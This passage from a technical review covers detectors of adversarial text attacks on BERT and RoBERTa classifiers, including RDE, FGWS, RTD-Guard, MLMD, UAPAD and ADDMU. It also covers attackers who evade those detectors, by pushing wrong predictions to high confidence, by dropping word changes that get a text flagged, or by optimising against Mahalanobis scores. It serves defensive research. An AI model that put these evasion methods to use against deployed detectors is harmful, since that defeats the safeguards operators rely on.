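Another of their tests is closer to ordinary use because they set the thresholds from clean text alone. They mixed equal numbers of clean IMDB reviews, adversarial reviews and AG-News items, then sorted them with their two-step method, which uses the layer 2 detector to find the news items and then the maximum softmax probability to find the attacks. The method sorted 91.4% of the texts correctly when the attack was TextFooler and 72.2% when it was TF-adjusted. If it recognised all the news items, as the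 first step's AUC of 100% suggests, it sorted 87% of the reviews correctly for TextFooler but only 58% for TF-adjusted.

The first step needs hidden features, and a customer has no equally good replacement. Chiang and Lee found that models were unsure about some out-of-distribution texts but quite confident about others, so the maximum softmax probability is unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution texts.

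### Why the two signals overlap

The victim model computes its class scores from the penultimate features with a linear map, so a change in confidence always comes from a change in those features. For a plain Gaussian and two classes, the squared Mahalanobis distance splits exactly into a part that determines the confidence and a part that does not. Let m be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other class. If the Gaussian of the predicted class gives m an average of M and a standard deviation of s, then

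d² = ((m − M) / s)² + r².

The term r² adds up the deviations in the other 767 dimensions, after removing whatever is correlated with m. The maximum softmax probability depends only on m:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Suppose M is 8 and s is 1. A text that has just crossed the boundary, with a confidence of 75%, has m = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. This is 6.9 standard deviations below the average, so a detector that looks only at m would almost certainly catch it. In the Mahalanobis distance, the same deviation adds 6.9² ≈ 48 to d². With 768 features, d² has a standard deviation of about 39 among clean texts, so the text is only 1.2 standard deviations above the average if its other features are typical. With 100 features, it is 3.4 standard deviations above. A density detector thus includes the confidence signal but dilutes it, which helps explain how a detector that uses only m can compete with one that uses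 768 features.

Hidden features can also reveal deviations in r², which the linear map ignores. A text with m = 8 has a confidence of 99.97%, so a detector based on the maximum softmax probability would treat it as normal. But if the text is seven standard deviations from the mean in a direction the linear map ignores, d² rises by 49. An unusually large m also makes a text more suspicious under the Gaussian but less suspicious under the maximum softmax probability. RDE's lead against TF-adjusted and BAE is consistent with attacks leaving traces in r², although the different clean texts could also explain part of it.

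With more than two classes, the maximum softmax probability also discards some of the output's information. AG-News has four classes, so a classifier's logits have three independent differences, which the detector reduces to one number. A customer who receives all four probabilities can recover those differences, because the log of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

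A customer with clean text could therefore fit a density to the log probabilities. Colombo and colleagues' results with raw logits suggest that this might work. With BERT, half-space mass depth had an AUC of 91.9% on the logits and 92.0% on the penultimate features. But the probabilities do not reveal the overall level of the logits, and a service that rounds them would erase most differences between confident answers. Colombo and colleagues did not test either limitation.

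### Detectors that examine the wording

A perplexity detector doesn't use the victim model, so it cannot detect whether odd wording has changed that model's answer. When Yoo and colleagues set it to flag 10% of clean Yelp reviews, it flagged only 16.3% of the adversarial reviews from each of BAE and TF-adjusted, compared with the 10% that random flagging would have caught.

FGWS tries to undo the attack and checks whether the victim model changes its mind:

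1. Find every word in the text that is rarer in the training data than a chosen frequency.
2. Replace each one with its most common near-synonym, taken from WordNet and from words with similar vectors, if that synonym is more common than the word itself.
3. Classify the new text and flag the original if the probability of its predicted class has fallen by more than a threshold.

FGWS relies on attacks using rare words. When Mozes and colleagues attacked a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB reviews with PWWS, the replacement words were on average about twelve times rarer in the training data than the words they replaced. In one SST-2 example, RoBERTa labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier labelled the new text negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS happened to restore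 both original words, and the label returned to positive with 99.9% confidence.

FGWS can sometimes correct the model's answer as well as detect the attack, while a density score alone can only detect it. The PWWS attack lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB from 93.4% to 41.0%, and FGWS's substitutions raised it to 75.4%. On unaltered texts, FGWS's substitutions lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 points on SST-2.

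RTD-Guard makes the same kind of comparison after masking suspicious pieces of text, which it finds from context instead of word frequency. Zhu and colleagues did not train its language model, ELECTRA, any further. They flagged an input if the probability of the predicted class changed by more than about 0.3.

If a customer can't send a mask symbol that the victim model recognises, deleting the suspicious pieces works almost as well as masking them. On AG-News, RTD-Guard flagged 96.2% to 97.6% of the adversarial texts from each attack when it deleted the pieces, compared with 97.5% to 100% when it masked them.

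RTD-Guard's lead over RDE is the best evidence so far that output probabilities can replace hidden features. But much of RTD-Guard's strength comes from what ELECTRA learned about language, so the result does not show that a model's outputs contain more information than its features. A model's owner could combine both signals. Zhu and colleagues tested only attacks on whole words, which resemble what ELECTRA learned to detect. They did not test misspellings or rewritten sentences.

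#### When only the label is visible

MLMD can work without probabilities, at the price of many more queries. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, mask each word of a text in turn and have RoBERTa, here used as a language model, suggest three words for the gap. A text of n words therefore yields 3n reconstructions. The victim model labels them all, and the score is

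S = (number of reconstructions with the original label) / (3n).

A clean text usually keeps its label when one word changes, so S is close to 1. An adversarial text often depends on a few particular words, and replacing one of them can restore the correct label.

With BERT as the victim model and TextFooler as the attack, MLMD classified 98.3% of texts correctly on AG-News and 94.6% on IMDB. It also worked against DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, with 93.8% accuracy on AG-News. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on clean and adversarial examples, so these figures are not directly comparable with RDE's detection rates. A defender without adversarial examples could still set a threshold from clean text, since the score does not depend on adversarial examples.

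Zhang and colleagues also trained detectors on the probabilities of the reconstructions, which improved detection only slightly. So with enough queries, labels alone contain most of the signal. But the average IMDB review in their data has 215 words and needs 645 extra classifications, which would be expensive for a customer who pays for each one.

### Using the weights without the training text

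Gao and colleagues designed UAPAD for users who have the victim model but not its data. It uses a universal perturbation, a single vector that changes the model's prediction for most inputs when added to the vectors representing their words.

To find the perturbation, Gao and colleagues start with texts from an unrelated dataset and adjust their word vectors until the victim model classifies each one with more than 85% confidence. They then use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect its output, to search for a fixed-length perturbation that pushes most predictions to the same class. The detector classifies each new text twice, once unchanged and once with the perturbation at half strength, and flags it if the two labels differ. The two passes can run in parallel, so detection takes hardly longer than ordinary classification.

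UAPAD was more accurate than RDE in eight of Gao and colleagues' nine tests on successful attacks. For TextFooler on AG-News, UAPAD's accuracy was 95.8% and RDE's was 85.0%. On IMDB the two were nearly level, and RDE had the higher F1 for two of the three attacks. UAPAD flags texts whose label changes easily, so it probably detects much the same thing as the maximum softmax probability, namely how close a text is to the class boundary. It needs gradients and must alter word vectors directly, so a customer who can only submit text cannot use it.

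Some recent detectors still require complete access to the victim model. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) assumes that the defender has the model's parameters and architecture, but not that they know which attack to expect.

### Fitting the density in another model

A customer could also train a substitute classifier on similar labelled text and fit RDE to that classifier's hidden features instead of the victim model's. None of the detectors described so far does this, so the approach is untested.

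A detector that uses a substitute model's features might catch or miss an attack, depending on which class it uses to measure density. If an attack fools the victim model but not the substitute, the substitute's features may look normal for the original class. A detector that measured density under the class closest to those features would then miss the attack. If it instead used the class the victim model predicted, the density would be low because the features would lie in another class's cluster. This amounts to detecting disagreement between the two models.

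The victim model and the substitute also disagree on some clean texts, which would cause false alarms. If each is wrong on 8% of texts in a two-class task, they could disagree on up to 16%, or fewer if they often make the same mistakes. An attack that fooled both models would remove the disagreement, and detection would again depend on whether the substitute's features were unusual for the wrongly predicted class.

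## Do the detectors recognise adversarial text, or only uncertain predictions?

The detectors recognise both, in proportions that vary with the dataset and the victim model. Standard attacks produce wrong predictions with low confidence, and density detectors partly pick up on that low confidence. If the attacker keeps changing words until the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer reaches at least 90%, RDE's AUC falls by about four points on average. The share of attacks it catches at a 10% false positive rate can fall by more than half.

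### The objection

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, argue that a detector could do well on published tests by flagging only uncertain predictions. Standard attacks stop as soon as the classifier's label changes, so most adversarial texts end up just across the decision boundary, where the two most probable classes have similar probabilities. Such a detector would miss any adversarial texts that the classifier mislabels with confidence, which Yin and colleagues call far-boundary examples.

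To check whether RDE relies on the shortcut, Yin and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest class probabilities for texts from TextFooler and from Pruthi, an attack that misspells words. The texts that RDE caught had smaller gaps on average than the texts it missed. They conclude that such detectors identify examples near the boundary instead of adversarial examples. But the measurement only shows a correlation between detection and low confidence. A text that has moved further into the wrong class may also be closer to that class's clean texts in ways unrelated to confidence.

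Several newer detectors also depend on adversarial examples lying near decision boundaries. Tuck and Verma start from this premise, and found that masking a word moved the features of adversarial texts about 1.9 times as far as those of clean ones. Gao et al. and Zhu et al. reason similarly. All three groups tested their detectors on standard attacks, so their results, including RTD-Guard's lead over RDE, may not carry over to attacks that produce confident wrong predictions.

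### How confidence changes the density

Suppose that the features consist of a single number z, and that two equally common classes have means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1. The log-odds of the positive class are then

½(z + 2)² − ½(z − 2)² = 4z.

An attack changes a negative text so that the classifier labels it positive with 60% confidence. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so z ≈ 0.10, and the text is 1.90 standard deviations from the positive mean. A detector that flags 10% of clean texts has its threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, so it flags this text too. If the attack continues until the confidence is 90%, the log-odds are 2.20, z is 0.55 and the distance falls to 1.45, so the detector misses the text. Any confidence above about 81% is enough to avoid detection.

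With means of −m and m, the log-odds are 2mz, and a text with log-odds L is m − L/(2m) standard deviations from the mean of its new class. The distances for three values of m are:

| Class means | 60% confidence | 90% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 1.90 | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| −3 and 3 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.23 |
| −4 and 4 | 3.95 | 3.73 | 3.43 |

With means of −3 and 3, even a text at 99% confidence is well beyond the threshold, and an attack would need 99.97% confidence to pass. When the classes are far apart, the model classifies most clean texts with extremely high confidence, so 99% is unusually low. The objection is therefore strongest where the classes overlap.

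With many features, a small change in confidence matters more, because the other dimensions dilute the signal. Suppose again that a plain Gaussian has 100 features and that the gap between the two logits averages 8 for clean texts, with a standard deviation of 1. If an attack leaves no other trace, the remaining 99 dimensions contribute about 99 to the squared distance. The logit gap adds 58 at 60% confidence, 34 at 90% and 12 at 99%, for totals of 157, 133 and 111. The 10% threshold is 118.5, so a typical text at 90% is still flagged, but one at 99% is not.

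### RDE at 90% confidence on film reviews

Yoo and colleagues had already tested RDE on confident attacks when they introduced it. They changed only the stopping rule of TextFooler and PWWS, so that the search continued until the victim model gave the wrong class a probability above 90%. They call this attacker adaptive, although its search uses the victim model's confidence, not RDE's score. The table gives the AUC on IMDB for RDE and, in the last column, for RDE+, for which they fine-tuned the victim model.

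| Attack and victim model | Standard attack | Above 90% confidence | Above 90%, RDE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 97.7% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 98.6% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| PWWS, BERT | 95.2% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 97.2% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

RDE's AUC falls by 2.8 to 5.7 points. (For TextFooler with RoBERTa, Yoo and colleagues print a loss of 5.0, but their AUCs differ by 5.7.) Because the AUC starts so near 100%, a loss of a few points is a large relative increase in ranking errors. For TextFooler with RoBERTa, the chance that RDE ranks a clean text as more suspicious than an adversarial one rises about fivefold, from 1.4% to 7.1%.

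Detectors that examine the wording improved, probably because a longer search changes more words. FGWS gained between 0.8 and 2.5 points, and perplexity gained between 2.0 and 6.0. FGWS reached 95.3% against PWWS with RoBERTa, overtaking RDE.

For RDE+, Yoo and colleagues fine-tuned the victim model in five small steps to make it as uncertain as possible about 80 adversarial texts from standard attacks. This moves such texts towards the boundary and away from both classes. RDE+ recovered between 0.9 and 2.5 points, and the RoBERTa classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed, from 95.1% to 95.2%. But the defender now needs attack examples and must alter the victim model, whereas RDE was attractive mainly because it required neither. The method also makes the detector depend more on uncertain predictions, because the fine-tuning makes the model more uncertain about adversarial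 texts.

### Four datasets and four attacks

Yin and colleagues tested confident attacks more widely, using TextFooler, BAE, Pruthi and TextBugger on SST-2, AG-News, Yelp and SNLI. In SNLI, the classifier decides whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks kept changing a text until the classifier gave a wrong class a probability of at least 90%, or 70% on SNLI. The researchers chose these thresholds so that average confidence was about the same for adversarial and clean texts.

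The table gives the percentage of adversarial texts that RDE flagged at a false positive rate of 10%, with BERT as the victim model. In each cell, the first figure is for the standard attack and the second for its far-boundary version.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | Pruthi | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62.9 → 31.9 | 44.2 → 19.5 | 41.4 → 20.0 | 72.4 → 29.5 |
| AG-News | 96.0 → 71.9 | 96.4 → 68.8 | 77.4 → 59.5 | 96.1 → 68.9 |
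| Yelp | 72.0 → 31.5 | 65.2 → 66.4 | 52.6 → 34.3 | 66.2 → 63.9 |
| SNLI | 46.3 → 43.1 | 41.7 → 34.6 | 34.6 → 31.2 | 51.8 → 47.8 |

Detection falls by more than half on SST-2, by about a quarter on AG-News and by much less on SNLI. On Yelp it collapses for TextFooler but hardly changes for BAE and TextBugger. The average over all 16 combinations falls from 63.6% to 45.2%.

Measured by AUC, the problem is no more severe here than Yoo and colleagues reported. RDE's AUC falls by an average of 4.1 points over these 16 combinations, compared with 4.2 over Yoo and colleagues' four. Yin and colleagues describe the problem as more severe mostly because of the choice of measure. Yoo and colleagues gave only AUCs for this test, and here a four-point drop in AUC goes with an 18-point drop in detection.

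The Yelp results deserve some caution. Yoo and colleagues report that RDE catches 97.9% of standard TextFooler attacks on Yelp with BERT, while Yin and colleagues found 72.0%. The two papers nearly agree on AG-News (95.8% and 96.0%) and differ by only three points on SST-2, so the Yelp gap probably comes from something specific to the texts or classifier. Some samples are also small. For example, the far-boundary Pruthi attack produced only 90 texts on SST-2, so a detection rate of 20% has a standard error of about four points.

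Attackers can produce adversarial text that the model classifies with high confidence with little loss of success and a modest increase in queries. On SST-2, the far-boundary version of TextFooler succeeded in 94.8% of attempts, compared with 95.1% for the standard version, and average queries rose from 95 to 108. In Yoo and colleagues' test with RoBERTa, average queries rose from 625 to 786. The success rates of weaker attacks fall further. On SNLI, BAE's success rate fell from 64.0% to 51.3%.

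### Is RDE "worse than random guess"?

Yin and colleagues highlight four far-boundary tests, covering the TextFooler and Pruthi attacks on SST-2 and Yelp, in which RDE's F1 ranges from 30.8% to 47.9%. They call this "worse than random guess", which they say has an F1 of 50%. Yet RDE's AUC on the same tests ranges from 72.6% to 85.2%, well above chance.

The explanation lies in the false positive rate. On a balanced test set, if a detector flags a share t of adversarial texts and 10% of clean ones, then

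F1 = 2t / (2t + (1 − t) + 0.1) = 2t / (t + 1.1).

An F1 of 45.0%, RDE's result for TextFooler on SST-2, therefore means that it caught about 32% of the attacks. Random flagging at the same false positive rate would catch 10%:

| Method | Clean texts flagged | Adversarial texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagging of one text in ten | 10% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
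| RDE, far-boundary TextFooler on SST-2 | 10% | 31.9% | 45.0% |

The coin toss reaches an F1 of 50% only by flagging half of all clean texts. If RDE also flagged half of them, it would catch at least 63% of the attacks, given its AUC of 81.5%, so it would beat the coin toss at that rate too. If an F1 below 50% meant a detector was worse than random guessing, the one that Yin and colleagues propose would also be worse against far-boundary BAE attacks on SNLI, where its F1 is 48.4%.

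RDE does perform at chance level in another of their experiments, which used an older kind of classifier, a one-layer LSTM that reads the words in sequence. Against standard TextFooler attacks on SST-2, RDE's F1 was 15.6%, meaning it caught about 9% of them, while FGWS's F1 was 86.2%. High-confidence attacks cannot explain this result, because the attack stopped once the label flipped. This LSTM's features were apparently unsuitable for RDE.

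### Does RDE use anything besides confidence?

If RDE detected only low confidence, it should perform worse whenever a detector based on maximum softmax probability does. Yin and colleagues tested both detectors on the same texts, and the table gives their detection rates for the standard and far-boundary versions of TextFooler.

| Dataset and victim model | Maximum softmax probability | RDE |
|---|---|---|
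| SST-2, BERT | 64.0 → 31.2 | 62.9 → 31.9 |
| SNLI, BERT | 56.7 → 26.8 | 46.3 → 43.1 |
| AG-News, RoBERTa | 93.5 → 30.5 | 90.6 → 57.0 |
| Yelp, BERT | 73.9 → 66.0 | 72.0 → 31.5 |

On SST-2, both detectors get worse at higher confidence, as the objection predicts. On SNLI, the maximum softmax probability catches less than half of what it did before, but RDE is almost unaffected. The results for AG-News with RoBERTa are similar, though RDE also gets much worse there. In those cases RDE must be detecting something other than uncertainty, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that such detectors merely find texts near the decision boundary is too strong.

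The Yelp result is stranger because the maximum softmax probability still detects twice as many texts as RDE, even though the attack was meant to hide low confidence. It detects more far-boundary texts than RDE in nine of the 16 combinations with BERT.

A confidence of 90% must therefore still be low for many of these classifiers, even though Yin and colleagues matched the average confidence of clean and adversarial texts. The distributions can differ greatly even when the averages match. Suppose nine out of ten clean texts have a confidence of 99.9% and the tenth has 60%, which gives an average of 95.9%. If every adversarial text had a confidence of 95.9%, the averages would match, but flagging every text below 99% would catch all the adversarial texts and only a tenth of the clean ones. A stricter test would match the whole distribution of confidence.

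Attacks on images can go much further past the boundary. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, used an attack that lets the attacker choose how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others. The detector they tested also uses hidden features, estimating the local dimension of the data around an input from the distances to its nearest neighbours. On a set of small photographs, its AUC was 99.1% when the attack stopped at the boundary, but 83.2% when the wrong class had to lead by 20. In a two-class text classifier, 90% confidence requires a lead of only 2.2.

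Lu and colleagues trained each detector on attacks with the same required lead as those in the test, so unfamiliarity with confident attacks does not explain the drop. Training one detector on a mixture of leads did not help, and its AUC on the photographs was at most about 84%, even for attacks that stopped at the boundary. The pattern was less regular for a second attack, whose detection improved at first as the lead increased.

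### Do confident attacks still read well?

If the model were confident enough in its wrong prediction, an altered text's features would lie among those of clean texts from the predicted class, and no density detector could flag the altered text without also flagging the clean ones. The only remaining defence would be that attackers could not make the model that confident without spoiling the text.

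Yoo and colleagues argue that this defence holds. They also generated attacks with a confidence of at least 99%, and report that these evade RDE but contain more grammatical errors, have higher perplexity and are less similar to the original texts. They think a human reader or another kind of detector could easily catch such attacks. However, all three measures are automatic, and Yoo and colleagues did not ask people to read the texts.

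Yin and colleagues examined attacks at about 90% and found little loss of quality. They used a program to count grammatical errors and paid three people per text to rate how strongly they agreed that its meaning was preserved, where 5 means "strongly agree". They used 50 examples from each of three attacks.

| Dataset | Errors relative to original, standard | Errors relative to original, far-boundary | Meaning, standard | Meaning, far-boundary |
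|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.117 | 1.129 | 3.96 | 3.90 |
| Yelp | 1.209 | 1.233 | 4.11 | 4.08 |

These findings do not conflict. Raising the confidence from 60% to 90% adds 1.8 to the log-odds, and going from 90% to 99% adds another 2.4, so an attack that goes from 60% to 99% moves more than twice as far as one that stops at 90%. Sometimes the attack reaches 90% without changing any more words. In one news item about a video game awards show, replacing "Video" with "tv" flipped the label with 57% confidence, while replacing "Game" with "play" flipped it with 90%. In another item, the attack changed an investment over "five years" into one over "five decades". The topic is still clear but the facts are different, and such changes are easy to miss in an average rating.

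The meaning of a text matters here for another reason. A classifier may be confident in the new label because the label is now correct. Yin and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of texts from standard attacks, and compared the texts their own detector caught with the ones it missed:

| Dataset and attack | Sentiment changed, caught texts | Sentiment changed, missed texts |
|---|---|---|
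| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% |

In one of the missed texts, the attack had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". This changes the sentiment, so the text is no longer adversarial by the usual definition, and there is no reason for its features to look abnormal. For BAE on SST-2, the detector caught 45.9% of all altered texts. Leaving out those whose sentiment had changed would raise that to about 65%. Yin and colleagues did not repeat this check for far-boundary texts, so it is unclear how many of RDE's misses on them are real failures.

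### ADDMU: testing whether a confident prediction is stable

The detector that Yin and colleagues propose, also called ADDMU, does not fit a density to hidden features. It measures how much a prediction changes under random disturbances, on the theory that a classifier can give an adversarial text a high probability and still be easy to sway. It works as follows:

1. Run the text through the victim model ten times with dropout switched on, so that a random 20% of the features in each layer become zero. Compute the variance of each class's probability over the ten runs, and average these variances.
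2. Make 100 copies of the text and mask random words in each. The masking rate is 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, with 25 copies for each. Average the probability that the copies lose, that is, one minus the probability of the class originally predicted.
3. Convert each of the two results to a p-value, the share of clean training texts whose result is at least as high.
4. Multiply the two p-values, and flag the text if the product is low.

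If a wrong label depends on three replaced words all being present, masking 20% of the words removes at least one of the three in 49% of copies. A clean review usually contains several signs of its sentiment, so its label stays the same more often. The second step resembles the masking in RTD-Guard and MLMD, but masks words at random.

Multiplying p-values is a standard method from the statistician Ronald Fisher. If the two are independent, a clean text has a product of P or less with probability

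P(1 − ln P).

Two p-values of 0.10 give P = 0.01 and a combined probability of 0.056. One clean text in ten would reach each result separately, and if the two measurements were independent, about one in 18 would produce a pair this unusual. They are unlikely to be fully independent, since both disturb the same model, so it is safer to set the threshold from clean texts.

The next table averages the detection rates for the four attacks, again with BERT and a false positive rate of 10%.

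| Dataset | RDE, standard | RDE, far-boundary | ADDMU, standard | ADDMU, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 55.2% | 25.2% | 60.6% | 55.0% |
| AG-News | 91.5% | 67.3% | 97.8% | 89.0% |
| Yelp | 64.0% | 49.0% | 75.2% | 73.2% |
| SNLI | 43.6% | 39.2% | 60.5% | 46.1% |

ADDMU has the higher average throughout, and its advantage over RDE grows from about 10 points for standard attacks to about 21 for far-boundary ones. But confident attacks still weaken its detection, which drops more than RDE's on SNLI and falls from 73.3% to 50.5% against TextBugger on SST-2. Part of ADDMU's advantage may also come from tuning, because Yin and colleagues chose its settings using 100 attacked texts per dataset, while RDE kept the settings from its original paper.

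On SNLI, dropout alone did better than the full method, which combines dropout with masking, against all four far-boundary attacks. Against Pruthi, dropout caught 60.7%, compared with 44.9% for the full method and 13.9% for masking alone. SNLI texts average about eight words, so masking even one may remove a word the correct answer depends on.

ADDMU is also much slower than RDE, because it needs at least 110 extra passes through the victim model for each text. Yin and colleagues average the dropout result over ten masked versions of the text, which could bring the total to about 200. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for a BERT classifier, 110 passes over their 2,444 news items would take about 16 minutes, compared with nine seconds for one pass. A customer who only receives probabilities could mask the text but not apply dropout, which requires control of the model.

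Yin and colleagues also added random masking to RDE itself, averaging its score over masked copies of each text. With BERT, this often recovered much of the lost detection. Against far-boundary TextFooler attacks, detection rose from 71.9% to 90.8% on AG-News and from 31.5% to 61.5% on Yelp. With RoBERTa on AG-News, the same change reduced detection from 57.0% to 48.1% for the far-boundary attack and from 90.6% to 61.7% for the standard attack. Masked text is itself unusual, and the masks may change RoBERTa's features more than the attack does.

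## What happens when the attacker takes the detector into account?

In tests on images, attackers who took a Mahalanobis detector into account evaded it completely. There is much less evidence for text. Yoo and colleagues accept that an attacker with full access to the victim model can defeat RDE, and apparently nobody has tested a density detector for text against an attacker who can see which texts it flags. It is safest to assume that the published detection rates hold only for attackers who ignore the detector.

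### What the attacker may know

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, sort attackers by how much they know about the detector. An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware of the detector and makes a static attack. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all the parameters. Many attackers on text could fall between limited and perfect knowledge, because they cannot look inside the system but can submit texts and see how it responds.

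| What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do | Tests on text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | Fool the victim model and hope | Most published tests |
| The method | Avoid texts of a kind the method usually catches | Yoo and colleagues, on RDE |
| The detector's verdicts | Drop any change that gets the text flagged | Raina and Gales, on a trained linear detector |
| All weights and parameters | Compute the exact score of a text before submitting it | For RDE, only an approximation |

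Seeing the detector's verdicts helps an attacker a great deal, because the attacker needs only one altered text to pass. At a false positive rate of 10%, RDE misses 3.4% of TextFooler's successful alterations of IMDB reviews. If every successful rewording of a review had an independent 3.4% chance of passing, an attacker who made 20 would get at least one past the detector about half the time. Rewordings of the same review have similar features, though, so their chances are not independent, and an attacker might succeed almost at once with some reviews and never with others.

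What the defender does with flagged texts determines how much an attacker learns. If a website publishes every review it accepts, the attacker can see whether each review was flagged, but the attacker learns far less from a company that only counts opinions and silently leaves out the flagged ones.

### Evidence from images

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the early image detectors they studied once their attacks took the detectors into account.

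Lee and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis detector against an attacker with full access. The attacker produced "garbage images", which have a small Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class but are not altered versions of real photographs. Lee and colleagues found that a preprocessing step that slightly changes each input before scoring was very useful for catching these images. Their test does not show whether an attacker could hide an ordinary adversarial image, which has to resemble a particular original.

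They also point out that full access is a strong assumption, because an attacker needs information about the training data to compute the class means and covariance. A more recent experiment suggests this requirement is less of an obstacle than it seems.

#### A detection rate that fell from 100% to 0%

An adversarial attack usually changes an image slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, did the reverse with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of everyday objects. The attack changes an image so much that people can no longer recognise it, but the classifier still gives the original, correct label with almost 100% confidence.

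In a small trial, five volunteers named 85% of the unaltered photographs correctly. For images altered about as much as in Borji's test of the informed attacker, they named only 9% correctly and said they could not tell for 78%. The maximum softmax probability flagged none of the altered images, because the classifier remained just as confident. A Mahalanobis detector that used the classifier's hidden features flagged all of them at a false positive rate of 5%.

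Borji then let the attacker take the Mahalanobis distance into account, and varied how much weight the attacker gave to evading the detector:

| Weight on evading the detector | Images that kept the correct label | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% |

The attack evaded the detector completely even with the smallest weight, and the images remained just as heavily altered. Only a much larger weight interfered with the attack's main goal.

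Borji got the same result with a second detector fitted to different photographs. The attacker therefore did not need the exact means and covariance, which weakens Lee and colleagues' point about access to training data. Borji concludes that the attacker only needs to know that this type of detector is in use. But both detectors used the hidden features of the same classifier, and the attacker had that classifier's weights. The experiment does not show that the attack would work for someone who can only submit images.

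The form of the Gaussian did not matter either. Borji tested detectors with one shared covariance and with a separate covariance for each class, at two layers. A version of the attack aimed at both layers reduced detection to 0% for all of them. One detector with separate covariances initially looked robust only because Borji had set its threshold on the same images used to fit it. At that threshold, it flagged 77% of new clean images.

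#### Why the result may not carry over to text

Borji's attacker had an easier task than someone attacking a text classifier. The original photograph already has features typical of its class, and the altered image only has to keep or regain them. An adversarial text has to move out of its own class's region and into a dense part of another's. It must also still make sense to a reader, whereas Borji's attack could turn the photograph into coloured noise.

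An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but has to replace a word with another whole word. Raina and Gales attacked the same Twitter classifier by replacing words and by making continuous changes to the word vectors. Replacing words shifted the average size of the features' principal components by 1.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for the continuous changes. Larger shifts may be harder to hide from a detector, although the word-replacement attack wasn't designed to hide them.

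Borji leaves text for future work, noting that it is less obvious how to make a large change to a text without changing the classifier's label. The experiment covers plain Mahalanobis detectors, not RDE's kernel PCA and MCD. It is still a strong warning, because a 100% detection rate against a static attack did not predict how the detector would do against an informed one.

### Evidence from text

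RDE seems to be the only density detector for text that researchers have tested against any kind of informed attacker. Yoo and colleagues' attacker knew the method and kept changing words until the victim model gave a wrong answer with high confidence. RDE remained more accurate than the plain Gaussian, but its lead roughly halved. For TextFooler with BERT, its lead in AUC shrank from 3.2 points to 1.7.

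Yoo and colleagues concede that an attacker with access to all of the model's parameters could easily evade RDE. They did not test this claim. Instead of attacking RDE's score directly, they used attacks with at least 99% confidence as an approximation. They leave a principled defence against informed attackers to future work.

An attacker with full access can calculate RDE's score for any text, but a suitable adversarial text may not exist. RDE accepts the features of clean texts from the wrong class, so the attacker has to edit a particular original until its features resemble theirs, without changing its meaning. This seems likely to work fairly often on long reviews, which can be edited in many ways. Short sentences allow fewer edits, but RDE is also much weaker on them to begin with. A direct test would have to report how many texts fool the classifier, pass the detector and, according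 to human readers, keep the original meaning.

#### An attacker who avoids flagged words

Raina and Gales came closer to such a test, but they used their trained linear detector. They repeated each attack and rejected any new word that made the detector flag the text. The table shows the share of correctly classified texts that were misclassified after the attack. For Linguaskill, the spoken English test, it shows the average increase in score on a scale from 0 to 6.

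| Collection | Words replaced or added | Ignoring the detector | Avoiding flagged words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25 | 70% | 19% |
| Twitter | 6 | 77% | 23% |
| AG-News | 40 | 65% | 16% |
| DBpedia | 25 | 52% | 14% |
| Linguaskill | 3 | +0.51 | +0.23 |

The attack kept between a quarter and a third of its original success rate on the four classification tasks, and 45% of its effect on the English test. Raina and Gales conclude that an attacker who knows about the detector can only make a much weaker attack.

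The detector makes the attacker's task harder, but the drop in attack success from 70% to 19% does not measure how well it resists an informed attacker, because the 70% includes texts the detector would have caught. Suppose the detector flags 90% of the successful static attacks on IMDB. Out of 1,000 correctly classified reviews, a static attack then fools the classifier on 700 and gets 70 of those past the detector. An attacker who avoids flagged words gets 190 past it, nearly three times as many.

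A better search would probably find more attacks that evade the detector. The attack by Raina and Gales replaces one word at a time and discards a replacement as soon as the detector flags the text, so it misses combinations in which one replacement gets the text flagged and a later one reverses that. The figures in the last column are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with access to the detector's verdicts could achieve. They also depend on the threshold, because a detector that flags more clean texts leaves the attacker fewer words to choose from.

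Raina and Gales report the constrained attack only for the linear detector, not for their Mahalanobis detector, so it is hard to say how a density detector would have done. An attacker can evade the linear detector by keeping one weighted sum of the features in the normal range. A density detector also reacts to deviations in other directions, which could make it harder to evade. But the plain Mahalanobis distance was worse than the linear detector at recognising static attacks on all five tasks. If it misses more altered texts, avoiding it should restrict the attacker less.

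### Does a score without a gradient protect the detector?

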